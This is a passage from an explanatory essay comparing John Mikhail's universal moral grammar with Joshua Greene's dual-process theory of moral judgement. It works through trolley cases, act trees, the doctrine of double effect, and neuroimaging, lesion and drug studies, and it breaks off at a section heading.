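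Mikhail (2011) opens *The Basic Elements of Rawls' Linguistic Analogy* with a passage in which David Hume makes a similar point. Hume thought it absurd that a separate original instinct should produce each moral feeling, because the number of our duties is "in a manner, infinite".

On its own, this argument shows only that people must have some general way of judging new cases. They might notice how closely a new case resembles familiar ones, or rely on the cached values that Cushman described. Mikhail needs the stronger claim that verdicts depend on the structure of an act rather than on surface resemblance. According to Mikhail and colleagues, judgements of permissibility depend on how a person mentally represents an action, not on superficial properties of its description, and they resemble judgements of grammaticality in this respect.

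*A Linguistic Analogy*, a set of lecture notes by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill, reconstructs the argument for this stronger claim. People's unreflective moral judgements involve an analysis that accords with rules. People do not know the rules, so a specialised unconscious process must carry out the analysis. Mikhail's main support for the premise about rules is that one needs a technical legal vocabulary to specify the kinds of harm that people intuitively grasp. (He has a separate argument, from the "poverty of the moral stimulus", that children could not learn such rules from experience alone.)

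### From a story to a structural description

According to Mikhail, the mind cannot apply moral rules directly to a story, because the story leaves out much of the information needed to apply them. For example, the usual text of the switch case says that the trolley will kill the workman, but not that anything will touch him, and it may not say what the bystander intends. The mind therefore first converts the story into a structural description.

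Munneke and Szymanik (2015), in *A Non-monotonic Extension of Universal Moral Grammar Theory*, summarise the stages of this conversion:

1. **Temporal structure.** The mind picks out the events and puts them in the order in which they happen, whatever order the story tells them in.
2. **Causal structure.** It works out who does what to whom, and with what result. This includes unpacking verbs. To kill a man is to cause his death, and a trolley that kills a man must first hit him.
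3. **Moral structure.** It classes the effects as good, bad or neutral. A death is bad, and preventing something bad is good.
4. **Intentional structure.** It works out which effects the agent aims at and which the agent merely foresees.

The story often contains little information for the last stage. Mikhail proposes that people presume good intentions unless they have evidence to the contrary, so they take the good effect to be the agent's end. They treat whatever the agent must bring about to reach that end as a means, and any other effect as a side effect.

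Mikhail draws the result as an *act tree*. He adapted the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who analysed how people do one thing by doing another. For example, a bystander turns the trolley *by* throwing a switch, and saves five people *by* turning the trolley. The trunk runs from the agent's first movement up to the agent's goal, and the side effects branch off.

Mikhail's (2017) lecture slides in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* include the trees for the switch and footbridge cases. The trunk of the switch tree shows the bystander throwing the switch, turning the train and thereby preventing it from killing the five. A branch leaves the trunk where the train turns. It shows the bystander causing the train to hit the workman, which is a battery and becomes a homicide when he dies a moment later.

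The trunk of the footbridge tree contains more violence. The bystander touches the man, throws him off the bridge and causes the train to hit him, which prevents the train from killing the five. The touch, the throw and the collision are all batteries on the trunk, and only the homicide is on a branch.

The man's death counts as a side effect of throwing him in front of the train because the bystander needs his body to stop the train but does not need him to die. If he survived, the five would be just as safe. Critics of the distinction between means and side effects have long complained that this sort of reasoning could excuse almost any killer. It does not excuse the bystander in Mikhail's model, because the collision is still a means and the relevant rule is about harmful contact rather than death.

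### The deontic rules

Once the mind has a structural description, it applies deontic rules to it. Munneke and Szymanik give their general form:

D(A) ↔ A(F₁, …, Fₙ)

An act *A* has deontic status *D* if and only if it has features *F*₁ to *F*ₙ. The act's description specifies who does what, when and in what circumstances. The status can be forbidden, permissible or obligatory. In standard deontic logic, each of these can be defined in terms of the others, since an act is permissible if it is not forbidden, and obligatory if not doing it is forbidden.

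Mikhail accounts for a large class of trolley verdicts with just two rules, a prohibition of battery and the doctrine of double effect.

Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, took his definition of harmful battery from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. The first edition, from the 1930s, listed five elements. There had to be an act, an intention to cause harmful or offensive contact, and a harmful contact, and the victim must not have consented, nor the agent have had a legal privilege such as self-defence. The second edition, from 1965, kept only the first three:

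harmful battery = act + harmful or offensive intention + harmful contact

The definition was shorter because the editors had moved consent and privilege into separate sections on defences, not because the law had changed. It therefore gives only a *prima facie* case, which holds unless the agent has a defence. When a boxer punches his opponent, for example, all three elements are present, but the opponent has consented.

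In his early work, Mikhail used a looser definition of battery, roughly contact without permission or privilege. He later judged it inadequate because it did not mention harm or make clear that the agent must act rather than merely fail to act. The requirement to act matters for the trolley cases, because without it a bystander who left the switch alone might count as committing battery against the five.

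The definition also covers indirect contact, so a person can commit battery with a trolley. In this area of law, people intend a result if they know it is practically certain, even if it is not their purpose. A bystander who throws the switch knows that the trolley will hit the workman, so he too has committed a prima facie battery and needs a justification.

The doctrine of double effect can provide one. It comes from Catholic theology and holds that a harm which someone foresees as a side effect can be permissible where the same harm would be wrong as an intended means. In Mikhail's version, an otherwise forbidden act is permissible if it meets four conditions:

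- The agent does not aim at the forbidden act itself (here, the battery), either as an end or as a means.
- The agent aims at the good effects and not at the bad ones.
- The good effects outweigh the bad ones.
- The agent has no morally better alternative.

### Four cases worked through

The bystander in the switch case meets all four conditions. He aims to save the five, and the battery is not his means of saving them. Five lives outweigh one, and he has no better option. Throwing the switch is therefore permissible.

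In the footbridge case, the bystander violates the first condition in three ways, because he intends the touch, the throw and the collision as means. The push is therefore forbidden, even if it would save five thousand people, because the number of lives matters only to the third condition. In Crockett's model, by contrast, enough lives will outweigh the aversion to pushing. Mikhail could add a justification for saving very large numbers of people, but these two rules do not include one.

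In the loop case, the bystander throws a switch to turn the trolley, as in the switch case. The trolley then hits the workman, and his body stops it before it reaches the five, so the collision is a means of saving them, as in the footbridge case. This puts the collision on the trunk of the tree, and the model therefore classes the act as forbidden.

In the other version of the loop case, a heavy weight behind the workman stops the trolley. The trunk now runs from throwing the switch, through the trolley turning and hitting the weight, to the rescue of the five. The trolley still hits the workman, but this collision is on a branch off the trunk, because the weight would have stopped the trolley anyway. The act meets all four conditions and is permissible.

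The trolley hits the workman before it hits the weight, so the harm comes before the good effect even though the harm is not a means to it. A simpler rule against acts that cause harm before good would wrongly forbid this one. The mind has to represent the agent's aims as well as the order of events, which is why Mikhail includes a separate stage for intentions.

The table compares the model's verdicts with the percentages of people who approved of each act. The first set of percentages comes from Mikhail's studies, and the second from a large web survey that Marc Hauser, Mikhail and three other researchers published in 2007.

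| Case | Is a battery the means? | Model's verdict | Approval in Mikhail's studies | Approval in the 2007 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | Permissible | About 90% | 85% |
| Footbridge | Yes | Forbidden | About 10% | 12% |
| Loop | Yes | Forbidden | 48% | 56% |
| Loop with weight | No | Permissible | 62% | 72% |

In both columns, approval follows the order the theory predicts. It is lowest in the two cases where a battery is a means and highest in the two where a battery is a side effect.

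The model fits some other philosophical cases less well. It correctly forbids the surgeon to take the visitor's organs, because cutting him open is a battery and a means. But in Foot's hospital case, making the gas that saves five patients releases lethal fumes that reach a sixth only as a side effect. All four conditions seem to hold, so the model permits what Thomson thought forbidden. Foot used this case as a reason to reject the doctrine of double effect. If most people also think making the gas is forbidden, Mikhail needs at least one more rule to distinguish this case from that of the diverted trolley.

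Munneke and Szymanik raise a more general difficulty about exceptions. In classical logic, adding premises cannot undo a conclusion that already follows, but people's moral conclusions can change when they learn more. Someone who hears that a burglar robbed a pharmacy will condemn him, and may change their mind on learning that he needed an expensive medicine to save his wife's life. Munneke and Szymanik therefore propose rules that hold by default. A bad act is impermissible unless there is an excuse or justification, and people assume there is none until they have evidence of one.

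Mikhail's treatment of battery already partly does this, since a prima facie case holds only until somebody raises a defence. The remaining difference is that an "if and only if" rule needs a complete list of defences in advance, and nobody has written one.

### Good judgements, poor explanations

Mikhail and colleagues reported three experiments in which a total of 125 men and women aged 18 to 60 judged whether acts were permissible. The participants' judgements were widely shared, did not depend on gender and agreed with the predictions of the act trees. But the principles they gave to explain their judgements varied widely, and they consistently failed to state the operative principles. Many also seemed puzzled by how strong their intuitions were, and by how these shifted when the researchers made small changes to the wording.

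Mikhail reports from this early work that verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases differed by far too much to attribute to chance, even with a sample of only 40. One participant he quotes wrote, "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable." Another noticed that the end result was the same in both cases and was intrigued by how to reconcile the two answers.

*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, a 2007 survey, tested this gap on several thousand visitors to a website. The researchers asked some participants who had judged two of the cases differently to explain why. They accepted any explanation that gave a factual difference between the cases as the reason for the different verdicts, whether or not a philosopher would think the difference mattered. Most participants failed to meet even this low standard. For example, saying that five lives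 are worth more than one explains why the bystander may throw the switch, but not why he must not push the man.

Hauser and colleagues concluded from their web survey and from studies of patients with brain damage that at least some moral judgements are universal and rest on unconscious, inaccessible principles. People's failure to explain their verdicts is good evidence that they do not reach them by consciously applying a principle, but it is weaker evidence that they apply one unconsciously. Greene would also expect people to explain themselves badly, since they can have an automatic feeling without knowing what caused it. Some survey respondents may also have had a good reason that they did not bother to type out.

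The pattern of verdicts, especially in the two loop cases, favours Mikhail's explanation over Greene's. Both cases involve a switch, a distant victim and no muscular force against anyone, so they are equally impersonal. If people still judge them differently, they must be sensitive to something like the distinction between means and side effects.

### The divided answers in the loop cases

The loop cases differed in the direction Mikhail predicted, but only by 14 percentage points in his studies and 16 in the 2007 survey. The switch and footbridge cases differed by about 80 points in his studies and 73 in the survey. If the distinction between means and side effects has the same effect in both pairs, it explains only about a fifth of the larger difference.

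A difference between Mikhail's footbridge and loop trees may explain the rest. The footbridge tree has three batteries on its trunk, two of which the bystander commits with his own hands, while the loop tree has only one, the collision. People might condemn an act more strongly when it involves more batteries, or when a battery comes earlier. But under the rules as Mikhail states them, one battery is enough to make an act forbidden and extra batteries make no difference, so the loop case should be as clearly wrong as the footbridge case. About half the participants approved of the act in the loop case.

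He could instead appeal to performance. The loop case is hard to picture, and some participants may have missed that the side track rejoins the main line. They would then have built the structural description of the ordinary switch case and approved. Others may have understood the track but disagreed, as philosophers do, about what the bystander was aiming at. If so, everyone could share deontic rules and still give different answers.

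If everyone applies the same two rules, though, the 48% who approved in the loop case must have missed that the workman was a means, and the 38% who disapproved in the version with the weight must have wrongly thought that he was one. These are high error rates for a process that is supposed to resemble a native speaker's grasp of grammar. Researchers could still test this explanation by asking participants whether the five would have survived if the workman had not been there. If Mikhail is right, those who answer correctly should disapprove almost unanimously in the loop case and approve almost unanimously in the version with the weight.

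The difference may also come from the phrase "heavy object", as Greene and colleagues suspected. The 2007 survey used very similar stories, so its larger sample does not answer this criticism. People may well object to a plan that treats a man as a heavy object, but then the result depends partly on an insulting phrase, not only on the structure of the act.

Martin argues in *Against the Linguistic Analogy* that, given recent experimental findings, either people lack the innate rules and concepts the theory attributes to them, or a grammar is the wrong model of moral thought. The loop results do not yet establish this, because nobody knows how much of the disagreement in people's answers comes from reading the story differently. But they suggest that the strict doctrine of double effect is at best one of several influences on people's verdicts.

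### Rules that fit and rules that people use

Even if the two rules predicted every verdict perfectly, it would not follow that people's minds contain them. A physicist can use equations of motion to predict where a cricket ball will land, and therefore where a good fielder will run. But instead of solving those equations, fielders seem to use a simpler method, adjusting their speed so that the ball appears to keep rising steadily. Similarly, a scholar might need the language of tort law to describe people's verdicts even if nothing in their minds resembled tort law.

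Mikhail relies on the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that one can study any information-processing system at three levels. In a pocket calculator, the top level is what the device computes, such as the sum of two numbers. The middle level is how it represents the numbers and the steps it uses to add them, and the bottom level is its circuits. *Universal moral grammar* gives special attention to the top level, on the grounds that a good theory of moral thought will often depend more on which problems the mind has to solve than on the neural mechanisms that solve them.

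This order is sensible, since it is hard to find out how a system computes something before knowing what it computes, but it does not fully answer the objection. If Mikhail's claim were only about the top level, it would not conflict with Greene's theory, which is mostly about the processes that produce the verdicts. Automatic emotion and controlled reasoning might together compute the function that Mikhail describes. The two theories are rivals because Mikhail also claims that people unconsciously represent acts as batteries, means and side effects, that these representations produce the verdicts, and that the emotion detected in Greene's brain scans is a response to them.

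Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018), in *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, looked for evidence of these representations that did not depend on the verdicts. They used linguistic probes, which test how people represent an act by examining the language they use or accept for it. The trolley cases illustrate how this might work. It sounds right to say that the bystander threw the man off the bridge in order to stop the trolley, but wrong to say that the bystander at the switch hit the workman in order to stop it. If people's reactions to such sentences match the act trees, the trees probably capture something about how people understand the story.

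In their first study, Levine and colleagues predicted how people would represent two classic moral dilemmas, and the results supported their hypothesis. Some other findings were unexpected, so they ran three more studies to look for explanations. A fifth study extended the method to a less familiar case, and they argued, based on a sixth, that the method captured people's representations better than an alternative approach.

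This is the right kind of evidence, and the unpredicted findings are reassuring in one way, because they show that the probe results could have contradicted the trees. But the evidence supports Mikhail's claim that people form structural descriptions much more than his claim that they apply rules to them. Crockett's model also uses structural descriptions, but it separates means from side effects without a rule about battery or double effect. To show that people apply rules as well, Mikhail would need cases in which his rules and her model give different verdicts.

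The description also may not always come before the verdict. In an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, participants read about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will harm the environment, and who says he does not care about the harm. They tend to say that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the side effect is good, they tend not to say that he brought it about intentionally. The chairman's aims are the same in both stories, so whether the effect is good or bad seems to change how people describe his intentions.

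Munneke and Szymanik suggest that people condemn the chairman and then refuse him the excuse that he did not intend the harm. To test this, they gave 241 people stories in which the side effect was either severe environmental damage or the loss of a single tree. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the harm as more intentional when it was severe (80) than when it was trivial (73). Participants who considered the act more immoral also tended to consider the harm more intentional (correlation 0.28).

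If the verdict does come first, probing people's descriptions of an act may partly reveal judgements they have already made. But these results also fit Mikhail's model, in which people class effects as good or bad before they infer the agent's intentions. A worse effect could therefore change the intention they attribute to the chairman before they reach any verdict about him. The correlation is weak and does not distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test them by giving people an excuse for the chairman that changes their verdict but not the harm, and checking whether the intention they attribute to him also changes.

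## Does emotion drive the judgement or follow it?

Greene and Mikhail agree that people feel worse about pushing a man off a footbridge than about throwing a switch. On both theories, the mind also has to analyse an act, at least roughly, before a person can react to it. They differ over what happens next. According to Greene, deontological answers are "driven by automatic emotional responses". Mikhail thinks that an unconscious appraisal has already classed the push as a wrong, and that the emotion responds to this. He finds the same idea in Charles Darwin and Herbert Spencer, who wrote of emotions that respond to right and wrong conduct. The two proposed sequences are:

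- **Greene:** analysis of the act → emotion → verdict
- **Mikhail:** analysis of the act → verdict → emotion

A brain scan could look the same whether emotion drives the judgement or follows it, since emotion and disapproval occur together either way. Studying people who have lost the emotional response should distinguish the two accounts. If Greene is right, these people should approve of the push more often than others do, but answer the switch case normally. If Mikhail is right, they should reach the same verdicts as everyone else but feel calmer about them.

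This test works only if the loss of emotion leaves the analysis intact. On either theory, someone who has also become worse at taking account of other people's intentions might approve of the push. Mikhail also accepts that the two claims may not differ at some levels of description of the brain. If the brain state that classes an act as wrong is itself partly emotional, it makes little sense to ask whether the emotion or the judgement came first.

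### The personal dilemmas as a list of crimes

In 2001, Greene and colleagues compared brain activity during personal and impersonal dilemmas and took the difference as a sign of emotion. Mikhail asked how a lawyer would classify the act in each of the same dilemmas. He counted a battery as purposeful if the agent aimed at the harmful contact rather than merely foreseeing it.

| Standard legal analysis | Personal dilemmas | Impersonal dilemmas |
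|---|---|---|
| Purposeful battery or intentional homicide | 22 | 1 |
| Rape or sexual battery | 2 | 0 |
| Battery that the agent foresees but does not aim at | 0 | 4 |
| Negligent failure to rescue | 1 | 0 |
| Other (fraud, theft, tax evasion, choices between risks) | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 25 | 19 |

Participants were therefore almost always considering a violent crime in the personal condition and hardly ever in the impersonal one. Violent crimes are also more upsetting than tax evasion. If a brain area is more active during the personal dilemmas, we cannot determine from this comparison whether it is responding to how upsetting they are, the type of wrong they involve, or both. Mikhail thinks the scans fit his own theory at least as well as Greene's. In his view, people unconsciously recognise battery, rape and murder, and this recognition produces the verdict, while the emotion merely accompanies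 it.

In a later experiment, the two features went closely together. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, adapted 32 of their moral dilemmas from Greene's set and had ten people rate how emotional the proposed acts were, from 1 to 7. The average was 5.9 for personal dilemmas and 3.0 for impersonal ones. Twenty of the 21 personal dilemmas scored between 5.3 and 6.7, and nine of the 11 impersonal ones scored between 1.1 and 3.0. The ratings varied so little within each group that the researchers could not compare more and less emotional dilemmas of the same kind.

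Mikhail is right about the design, but this does not establish his own explanation. He classes smothering the crying baby as battery and homicide, and he thinks the possible legal defences for the personal dilemmas are weak. Yet most participants in the 2001 study approved of smothering the baby. Recognising a battery therefore cannot settle the verdict by itself, and he needs to explain why people accept a defence that he thinks the law would not. His criticism is also weaker against the 2004 study's comparison of different answers to difficult personal dilemmas.

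Researchers could avoid the confound by studying acts that people find upsetting but not wrong. Cushman's studies of pretend violence come close to this. Stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife is not battery, yet discomfort with such acts predicted deontological answers. This is hard for Mikhail to explain, because people cannot be averse to these acts as a result of having classed them as wrong. He could reply that some people's minds are quicker to detect battery in anything that resembles it, and that this explains both their discomfort and their answers.

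### What activity in the "emotional" areas means

Even with better dilemmas, inferring emotion from brain activity would still be a reverse inference. In *The dual track theory of moral decision-making*, the philosopher Colin Klein reviewed later research on the cortical areas that Greene and colleagues identified and concluded that none is specific to emotion or to cognition. Each is active in many tasks of both kinds, so activity there is weak evidence that a participant was having an emotional response.

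Klein also argued that different brain activity in two conditions is not strong evidence that people use two separate processes, because they may use one process to different degrees. In the same way, a single car engine runs harder uphill than on the flat. He suggested that moral decisions draw on a common network for *self-projection*, the ability to imagine oneself in other situations and from other points of view.

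This proposal fits the fact that most of Greene's "emotional" areas belong to the default mode network. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025), a broad attack on the dual-process theory, cites evidence that activity in this network during a memory task depends on how much detail people hold in mind, not on the emotional tone of the experience. Greene has since accepted that the network's response to personal dilemmas is better understood as imagining events than as emotion in itself.

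Greene can still give emotion a role by treating the imagined scene as its cause. Amit and Greene (2012) found that people who tend to think in pictures gave fewer utilitarian answers to difficult personal dilemmas, and that disrupting people's visual imagery made utilitarian answers more common. Perhaps people who cannot picture the man falling are less horrified by the push. But a picture also contains information that the text of a dilemma leaves out, such as the hands on the man's back and the impact of the trolley. Mikhail could say that people without a picture build a poorer structural description and so miss some of the batteries. The imagery experiment fits Greene's theory well, but it does not rule out Mikhail's explanation.

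### Newer evidence on the order of events

The 2001 experiments had nine participants each, whereas Frederic Hopp and colleagues (2023), in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, scanned 64 people while they judged short descriptions of moral wrongs and of breaches of convention. The moral wrongs produced more activity in brain areas used to think about other people's minds. Different types of wrong also produced distinguishable patterns across the cortex. Both findings fit Mikhail's view that the mind first works out intentions and then sorts acts into types. But Greene could reply with Mikhail's own argument about the 2001 dilemmas, because cruelty and disloyalty presumably differ in how they feel as well as in what type of wrong they are.

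Brain scans are too slow to show which of two mental events came first when they are a fraction of a second apart. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, is much faster. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe EEG and imaging studies suggesting that the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear, identifies moral violations before people experience any emotion. This area helps people distinguish intended harm from accidents. When researchers disrupt it, participants pay less attention to intentions and may judge that a failed attempt to hurt someone is acceptable. The EEG studies suggest that processing continues in the amygdala, and both areas send information to the vmPFC.

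This order supports Mikhail's claim that the mind analyses intentions and causes before a person feels anything, but it does not show that the mind has also judged the act by then. Greene and Mikhail both think analysis comes first, so early brain activity that differs between intended harm and accidents could reflect either that analysis or a judgement that the act is wrong. To separate the theories, researchers would need a brain signal that differs between forbidden and permissible acts when the intentions and the harm are the same, and they have not agreed on one.

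Shenhav and Greene (2014) tried to separate the parts of a judgement by asking different questions about the same dilemmas. For some dilemmas, participants in a scanner said which option would do the most good. For others, they said which option felt worse, or which was more morally acceptable overall. Ratings of how much good an option would do and how bad it felt both helped to predict the overall moral judgements. Amygdala activity rose with how bad the harmful act felt and with disapproval of it. The vmPFC was most active when participants made the overall judgement.

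These results favour a revised dual-process theory in which the amygdala supplies an emotional reaction and the vmPFC weighs it against the expected benefits. A defender of Mikhail can reply that the amygdala results are correlations, and that people who say an act feels worse may partly be reporting that they think it more wrong. The revision also gives conflict between the two processes a smaller role. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane cite a 2015 study by Hutcherson and colleagues that found no sign that brain areas associated with emotion and those associated with costs and benefits inhibit each other. People seem to weigh the two kinds of information together, which is closer to how they would normally describe thinking through a hard decision.

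### Patients with damage to the vmPFC

Patient studies come closest to testing what happens to moral judgement when emotion is removed. Koenigs and colleagues recruited six patients whose vmPFC had been damaged on both sides of the brain by burst aneurysms or tumour surgery. Their intelligence and reasoning were largely normal, but emotionally charged pictures did not produce the usual changes in their skin conductance, a measure of sweating. Interviews and reports from relatives also indicated that they had lost much of their capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers compared them with 12 people who had brain damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people.

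Everyone judged 50 scenarios, of which 18 were non-moral, 11 impersonal and 21 personal. The researchers divided the personal dilemmas by how much the comparison groups agreed. Almost nobody approved of the act in the eight "low-conflict" dilemmas, such as abandoning a baby to avoid having to look after it. The other 13 were "high-conflict", such as smothering a baby to save a group of people.

| Dilemmas | Patients' odds of approving, relative to healthy people | Relative to people with other brain damage |
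|---|---|---|
| All personal | 2.81 times | 3.30 times |
| High-conflict personal | 4.70 times | 5.38 times |
| Low-conflict personal | No difference | No difference |
| Impersonal | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Odds are the chance of approving divided by the chance of not approving. If a healthy person had a 40% chance of approving of a high-conflict act, odds 4.70 times as high would give a patient a 76% chance. With only six patients, these figures are imprecise, and the difference from healthy people was only just statistically significant. But the patients approved at a higher rate than either comparison group in all 13 high-conflict dilemmas.

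Ciaramelli and colleagues (2007) found much the same in seven patients with vmPFC damage and 12 healthy people. The patients were more willing to accept harmful acts in personal dilemmas, and they accepted them more quickly. They answered impersonal and non-moral dilemmas normally. The speed is useful evidence because people who no longer have an emotional response to overcome should take less time to approve of the push. In 2010, Moretto and colleagues measured skin conductance while people considered such dilemmas. Comparison participants showed a response before approving of a personal harm, but patients with vmPFC damage did not.

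Greene predicted these results. If emotion merely followed the verdict, losing it should have left the patients' answers unchanged. Mikhail's defenders have several possible replies, though some are stronger than others.

The first concerns the wording. Koenigs and colleagues asked "Would you … in order to …?", whereas Mikhail's theory is about what people judge permissible. A patient might think it wrong to push the man and still say he would do it, especially if he expects to feel no guilt. However, Ciaramelli and colleagues found a similar pattern when patients judged whether acts were acceptable, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

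A second reply uses the low-conflict dilemmas. The patients rejected every one of these acts, although raters found these dilemmas as emotional as the high-conflict ones. It seems a person can recognise a serious wrong without the normal feelings about it. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients were applying moral rules they still knew. But abandoning a baby for one's own convenience has no great benefit to outweigh the harm, so someone who judged only by consequences would reject it too. The low-conflict answers therefore show that the patients had not lost moral judgement in general, but not that they still had a rule against using a person as a means.

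The most serious reply is that the damage may have affected the appraisal as well as the emotion. Liane Young, Antonio Damasio and others later studied nine patients with vmPFC damage (Medical Xpress, 2010). The patients were unusually lenient about attempted harms, and Demaree-Cotton and Kahane report that they even judged attempted murder permissible. If they give too little weight to intentions, they may treat harm used as a means like harm that is a side effect. They would then see little difference between the footbridge and switch cases, as Mikhail's theory predicts for someone whose appraisal ignores intentions.

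The researchers suspected that the patients lacked the appropriate emotional response to harmful intentions, so that a patient would know someone had tried to commit murder but not react to it. Levine and colleagues' linguistic probes could help test this. If patients agree that the bystander threw the man off the bridge in order to stop the trolley, they have represented the push as a means. If they still approve of it, the damage must have affected something that happens after the structural description. Mikhail could still say that the damage affected the deontic rule and not the emotion, but he would need a way to tell the two apart.

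Greene still treats studies of patients as some of his best evidence, though he concedes in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision". Studies of other conditions that reduce emotion have found similar results. Mendez and colleagues (2005) found that patients with frontotemporal dementia, a degenerative disease that often blunts emotion, were unusually likely to approve of pushing the man. Alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising one's own emotions, is also associated with more utilitarian answers. All these groups differ from other people in more than one way, so Demaree-Cotton and Kahane are right to urge caution in using them to explain normal judgement.

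### Greene and Moll on the same patients

The neuroscientists Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza agreed that the patients had lost something emotional, but argued that the patients' answers were evidence against Greene's theory. Quinlan and Cohen recount one of their objections, which was that the damage included an area at the front of the brain that Greene had linked with the control needed to reach a utilitarian answer. If people need that area to overcome their emotions, patients without it should give fewer utilitarian answers, but these patients gave more.

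Greene replied that the crucial damage was to the medial areas. It removed the patients' emotional response, so they had nothing to overcome and didn't need the control that the damaged part of the dlPFC would have provided. He argued that other parts of the dlPFC were intact and could still be used to compare one death with five. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza were not persuaded, because the 2004 scans had not specifically linked those parts to utilitarian answers in difficult dilemmas. Greene's reply is coherent, but he had to assign the utilitarian reasoning to a different area after seeing the result, which makes the anatomical part of his theory look rather flexible.

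*When Morality Is Hard to Like*, published in Scientific American, raises another objection, based on the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money. If the second player accepts, both get their shares. If not, neither gets anything. A calculating second player would accept even a tiny share. But in an earlier study by Koenigs and Daniel Tranel, patients with vmPFC damage refused unfair offers more often than other people did, apparently out of anger, so they were not emotionless calculators.

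Moll and de Oliveira-Souza proposed instead that vmPFC damage impairs *prosocial sentiments*, such as guilt, compassion and empathy, but spares anger and frustration. On this account, patients are readier to sacrifice the man on the bridge because they feel less compassion for him, and they refuse insulting offers because they can still get angry. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza think the brain creates prosocial sentiments by combining emotional states with thoughts about future outcomes, so reason and emotion do not compete. *Impairment of prosocial sentiments is associated with frontopolar and septal damage* (Moll, Zahn and colleagues, 2010) later supported the link between these sentiments and brain anatomy in patients with frontotemporal dementia. The study examined guilt, pity and embarrassment, so it is more direct evidence for the account of what such patients feel than for the account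 of how they answer dilemmas.

Koenigs and colleagues had explained the ultimatum game similarly. They pointed out that refusing an unfair offer involves the patient's own frustration, whereas a sacrificial dilemma involves concern for someone else. The ultimatum results rule out a version of the dual-process theory in which the patients feel nothing, but Greene needs to claim only that they lack a normal response to harming people. He and Moll disagree mainly about whether emotion and reasoning compete or combine. Neither view gives Mikhail much support, because both hold that feeling contributes to the verdict.

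### Damage and reduced activity in the amygdala

In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, Jack van Honk and colleagues (2022) studied five people with damage confined to the basolateral amygdala on both sides of the brain. This part of the amygdala helps animals to choose actions by their expected outcomes. Healthy people often accepted sacrificing one person to save many, but the five patients tended to refuse, even when thousands would die as a result. If the amygdala produces the emotional response to the push, one might expect people with a damaged amygdala to give more utilitarian answers, not fewer.

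This result counts against any simple version of Greene's theory in which the amygdala produces deontological answers. It fits Cushman's distinction between actions and outcomes better. Patients who have trouble using expected outcomes to guide a decision would have to rely on the cached value of the act, which does not change with the number of lives saved. Greene could reply that the damage spared other parts of the amygdala, which might still produce an emotional reaction to harming someone. On this reading the theory survives, but "the amygdala" is too broad a term for the source of that reaction.

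The patients' answers also oddly resemble Mikhail's two rules, which forbid pushing the man however many people it would save. If people with basolateral amygdala damage judge by these rules alone, healthy people must have another process that overrides the rules when an action would save many people, and Mikhail's theory does not describe one. Five patients are weak evidence for this interpretation, but it suggests that each theory may describe part of how healthy people judge.

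The findings on psychopathy are also less clear than those from the vmPFC studies. Glenn, Raine and Schug (2009) found that people with more psychopathic traits had less amygdala activity when they considered personal dilemmas. In a *Letter to the Editor* replying to Tassy and colleagues, the researchers added that psychopathy went with *more* dlPFC activity but had no significant relation to participants' answers. Mikhail would predict this combination of less apparent emotion and no detectable change in verdicts. Greene can reply that another study found more utilitarian answers among psychopaths with low anxiety, and that a non-significant result does not show that psychopathy and verdicts are unrelated. Reduced amygdala activity is also only an indirect sign of reduced emotion, so a critic of reverse inference should be as careful with this result as with the 2001 scans.

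### Changing the response with drugs

Drug studies avoid one problem with studies of patients, because researchers can compare the same healthy person with and without the drug. Crockett and colleagues (2010, *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*) gave volunteers citalopram, which raises serotonin levels, on one occasion and a placebo on another. They also tested a drug that acts mainly on a different chemical, noradrenaline. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which pill was which. After taking citalopram, volunteers were more likely to judge harmful acts forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally salient, as in the footbridge case.

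(Citalopram is an antidepressant, so this may seem backwards. Its benefits for mood usually take weeks to appear, whereas a single dose can make people more emotionally reactive for a while.)

The volunteers also played the ultimatum game, and citalopram made them less likely to refuse unfair offers. Refusing an offer takes money away from the other player, so a stronger aversion to harming people could explain both results. The vmPFC patients did the opposite in both tasks, accepting more sacrifices and refusing more offers. This supports Moll's view that a specific feeling about harming others matters, rather than emotion in general.

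The change in people's verdicts is important to the dispute with Mikhail because, if emotion only responds to a verdict, strengthening the emotion should make people more upset about pushing the man but no more likely to forbid it. Perkins and colleagues (2012) found the opposite change with lorazepam, a drug that reduces anxiety, which made people more willing to approve of such harms.

Serotonin affects much more than emotion, so citalopram might have changed how the volunteers analysed the acts. But that explanation would have to account for why the drug affected judgements of the emotionally salient harms and not the others. Mikhail could instead say that the drug affected performance, much as alcohol can affect someone's speech without changing the grammar they know. He would then accept most of what Greene claims, that emotion influences the verdicts people actually give, and keep the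 rules as an account of the verdicts they would give if nothing interfered. As with any appeal to performance, he would need independent evidence of what those verdicts would be.

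## Do utilitarian answers require deliberation?

The patient and drug studies mostly test Greene's claim that emotion favours deontological answers. He also claims that utilitarian answers depend on controlled reasoning. If so, time pressure or mental load should make utilitarian answers rarer or slower without slowing deontological ones.

This prediction depends on how the two processes interact, which the theory leaves rather vague. Many psychologists read it as a sequence, in which an automatic response comes first and reasoning sometimes corrects it. Quinlan and Cohen point out that other arrangements would have different effects. If the processes ran in parallel and the first to finish determined the answer, they would not interfere with each other, and the faster one would nearly always determine the answer. If the mind waited for both to finish, deontological answers would be slow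 too. Finding no delay for utilitarian answers is therefore stronger evidence against the sequence than against the general idea of two processes.

### The dilemmas behind the 2001 delay

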